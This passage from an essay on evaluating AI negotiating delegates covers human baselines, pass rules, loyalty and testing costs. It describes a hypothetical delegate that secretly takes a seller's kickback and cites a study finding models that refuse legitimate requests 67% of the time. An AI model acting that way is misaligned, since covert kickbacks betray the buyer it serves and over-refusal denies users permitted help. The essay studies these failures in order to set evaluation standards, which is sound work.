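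*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, uses two baselines for every task: a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat, and the best attempt by at least two experts, whom the developers paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Beating only the weak submission shows that a system isn't useless. The unaided-human floor is close to the weak baseline for a poor haggler and close to the expert one for a good haggler.

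Comparing an AI alone with a person alone also leaves out the person who uses AI. The car buyer could ask a delegate for advice and then haggle for herself. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that researchers too often treat the solo comparison as the only one worth making. For a first study, they suggest giving software problems to people alone, to AI alone, and to people working with AI either live or in turns. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) similarly evaluates a person working with AI by whether the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. By the same logic, a delegate that beats the unaided buyer may still do worse than the buyer would with a good adviser.

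A delegate that beats a human baseline has done better than certain people on certain tasks under certain conditions. That is useful to know, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) recommends using human performance in roughly this way, as a floor that puts a system's score in perspective. But readers also need to know how the baseline was set. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how long they had and how their test differed from the AI's. A provider that advertises "a third better than you would do alone" could reasonably publish the same details.

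### Three ways to combine the tests

The European Union's AI Act raises a similar problem by requiring an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems without defining it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, ask whether a system should have to beat the average person or the best one, and on one measure or on all of them. Their main example is skin cancer detection software, which can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. A single combined score hides how often the software makes each mistake, but using separate scores means someone has to set a pass mark for each.

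For delegates, a tester could require a pass on all four tests. Or the floor could decide which delegates people may sell, with a graded score for captured share on top. A third possibility is a weighted total, here with up to 80 points for captured share (relative to B's) and 20 for loyalty:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor alone | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
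| All four tests | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Floor, then a grade | 20% | 50% | 40% | 50% | Fail |
| Weighted total out of 100 | 52 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 40 |

Requiring a delegate to pass all four tests answers the objection, because passing one test cannot excuse failing another. But this rule could ban an honest, careful $5 delegate whose small model never reaches 35%. Each extra test also adds a chance of wrongly failing a good delegate. If each test did so 5% of the time, independently of the others, a good delegate would pass all four only 81% of the time.

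Liu's main score uses a rule of this kind. A delegate succeeds only if it reaches the correct outcome and commits no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 models succeeded in 6% to 75% of negotiations, while a careful rule-based negotiator, written with inside knowledge of the test, succeeded in 92%. But any deal within the principal's limit can count as a correct outcome, no matter how bad the price, so Liu separately reports how much value the delegate captured.

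If the floor is combined with a grade, the cheap delegate stays on sale and buyers can see that it bargains weakly. That deals with A, but C gets twice A's grade and D gets the same grade as B.

The weighted total ranks C above the honest A. This has some merit, since a buyer who had to choose between them would pay $400 less with C. But C's provider already had an offer of $9,000 and only had to accept it. If the pass mark is 60, C passes and its provider keeps the $200. As under the floor, the buyer's gain excuses an avoidable loss, though the gain now has to be larger. Giving loyalty more weight would help. Once it is worth more than 50 of the 100 points, no disloyal delegate can outscore a loyal one, but loyalty is then effectively a separate requirement.

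Weighted totals make more sense for training than for deciding what to sell. Huang and colleagues trained small models with a reward equal to task success minus half the amount of private information leaked, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this formula, a delegate that succeeded completely and leaked everything would score 0.5, more than the 0.33 for one that made a little progress and leaked nothing. This is harmless as long as training improves both measures, which it did. Leaks fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges, and success rose by up to 11. Huang and colleagues reported the two measures separately when they evaluated the finished models.

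Loyalty can't stand alone as a requirement either. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading models and found three that refused far too much. These leaked secrets in only 3% of their main tests, compared with 12% for the nine best models overall, so a test that counted only leaks would have put them first. But they turned down legitimate requests 67% of the time, compared with 14%. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills for people.)

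The best arrangement combines parts of the first two rules. A delegate would have to meet the floor, be loyal and take basic care before it could be sold, and its captured share would be published as a grade. A's provider would have to add the free round of haggling, D's provider would have to make D haggle, and C's provider would have to give up the kickback. The honest $5 delegate would stay on the market with a low grade. Britain's law on automated vehicles also sets more than one aim, so that a good average can't make up for careless driving.

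C's provider might object that kickbacks allow it to offer its delegate for free. If so, it can tell the buyer that it takes $200 from the seller and let her decide. If she gives informed consent, the payment is a fee, and she can compare it with the $5 that others charge.

### When a worse price is acceptable

It is less obvious that the floor should be a condition for sale. Suppose a buyer who haggles for a living could get a car for $9,000 herself, but negotiating would take a day in which she could otherwise earn $400. A delegate pays $9,150 for the same car and charges her $5.

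| | Price | Fee or lost earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert buyer alone | $9,000 | $400 | $9,400 |
| Delegate | $9,150 | $5 | $9,155 |

The delegate fails by $150 on price alone but passes by $245 when the value of the day is included, so a floor based only on price would wrongly rule it out.

Counting time fixes this but gives providers an easy way to pass the test. A provider could assume that every customer's day is worth $400, including customers who enjoy haggling or would have settled in ten minutes. The buyer should set the figure before the purchase. She might tell the delegate that she will accept a price up to $200 above what she would get herself.

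Once she has made that choice with good information, though, her consent is most of what justifies using the delegate, and the floor adds little. The floor matters more for people who never made such a choice and just assumed the software would do better than they could. For them, a provider should have to show that it does, with time and fees included.

How well a delegate must perform also depends on its role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a hospital might accept software less accurate than its existing procedure if the software only decides which patients most need to see a dermatologist. Likewise, a delegate that collects opening offers for the buyer to negotiate herself doesn't have to match her final price.

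### One deal and a hundred deals

E fell below the floor because another buyer turned up. Suppose the prices E pays for similar cars are normally distributed, with a mean of $9,200 and a standard deviation of $300. E would then pay more than $9,700 about once in 21 purchases without doing anything wrong. A rule that punished every such purchase would push delegates to accept early offers, because holding out occasionally goes wrong.

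Over 100 purchases, luck would typically shift E's average by only about $30, so a tester could be confident that E beats $9,700. D's luck would not last over that many purchases. If sellers' opening offers average $9,900, D's prices will too, and D will fail the floor. A's $100 advantage is harder to confirm because, with the same spread, luck would typically shift an average over nine purchases by that much.

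The floor and captured share should therefore apply to a record of many deals, ideally with good and bad hagglers counted separately so that gains for one group don't hide losses for the other. The conduct test can distinguish D from E after a single deal. One deal can also be enough to show disloyalty, because bad luck may explain a high price but not a kickback.

### Hard bargaining, rising standards and expense

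Rewarding delegates for the share they capture could make them bargain harder than their principals want. Someone buying a car from a neighbour may not want software to haggle over the last $50. Counting a missed deal as zero removes part of the problem. A delegate that closes 95% of its deals and captures 50% in those then averages 47.5%, while one that captures 60% but closes only 70% averages 42%. Liu tested a rule that never conceded, and the other side walked away in 97% of negotiations.

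That doesn't help the neighbour, because harsh bargaining can also succeed. A tester could stop giving credit above the comparator, so that pushing beyond 35% doesn't raise a delegate's grade. Buyers should also be able to tell a delegate to go easy, and the tester should check that it obeys. The instruction may not work, since telling agents to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices in Anthropic's market.

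A comparator based on the best available delegate has a different problem, because it rises with every new model. The simplest solution is to base any requirement on a competent human and report the best AI delegate's result only for information, with a date, such as "the best delegate tested in January 2027 paid $9,000". A regulator that wants a rising standard can update it once a year and give notice. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems are already expected to keep up with the general state of the art, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

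The unaided result can also change. The people in *AppSci-Bench* could use an AI coding assistant, and a car buyer without a delegate can ask a chatbot what to offer. As this kind of advice gets better and more common, buyers will do better without a delegate and the floor will rise.

More tests also cost more money. A $50,000 round of testing adds 50 cents to each of 100,000 purchases but $50 to each of 1,000, which would put a small provider selling a $5 delegate out of business. If an independent body ran one standard set of test negotiations for everyone, small providers wouldn't each have to design their own.

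The cheapest tests need no people. Liu's main checks are fixed rules that a computer applies to the record of a negotiation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes using one language model to judge another's loyalty, which is also fast. However, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* warns that such judges tend to prefer longer answers and their own output. Someone should compare a sample of these models' verdicts with those of human experts.

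Human comparisons are expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest screening systems with automated tests, then with simulated people, and saving real participants for systems close to release. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* proposes a way to choose which tasks to repeat with a person alone or an AI alone, so that a limited budget is as useful as possible for reaching a decision.

How much testing is reasonable depends on what the principal could lose. For a delegate that buys phones, automated checks for carelessness and kickbacks plus a comparison with shop prices would probably be enough. A delegate that buys houses should also be tested against competent human negotiators, have its record reviewed by outsiders, and be required to get the buyer's approval before it commits her. On a $300,000 house, a 1% shortfall costs the buyer $3,000, so $300 of testing per sale would pay for itself if it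 recovered a tenth of that shortfall.
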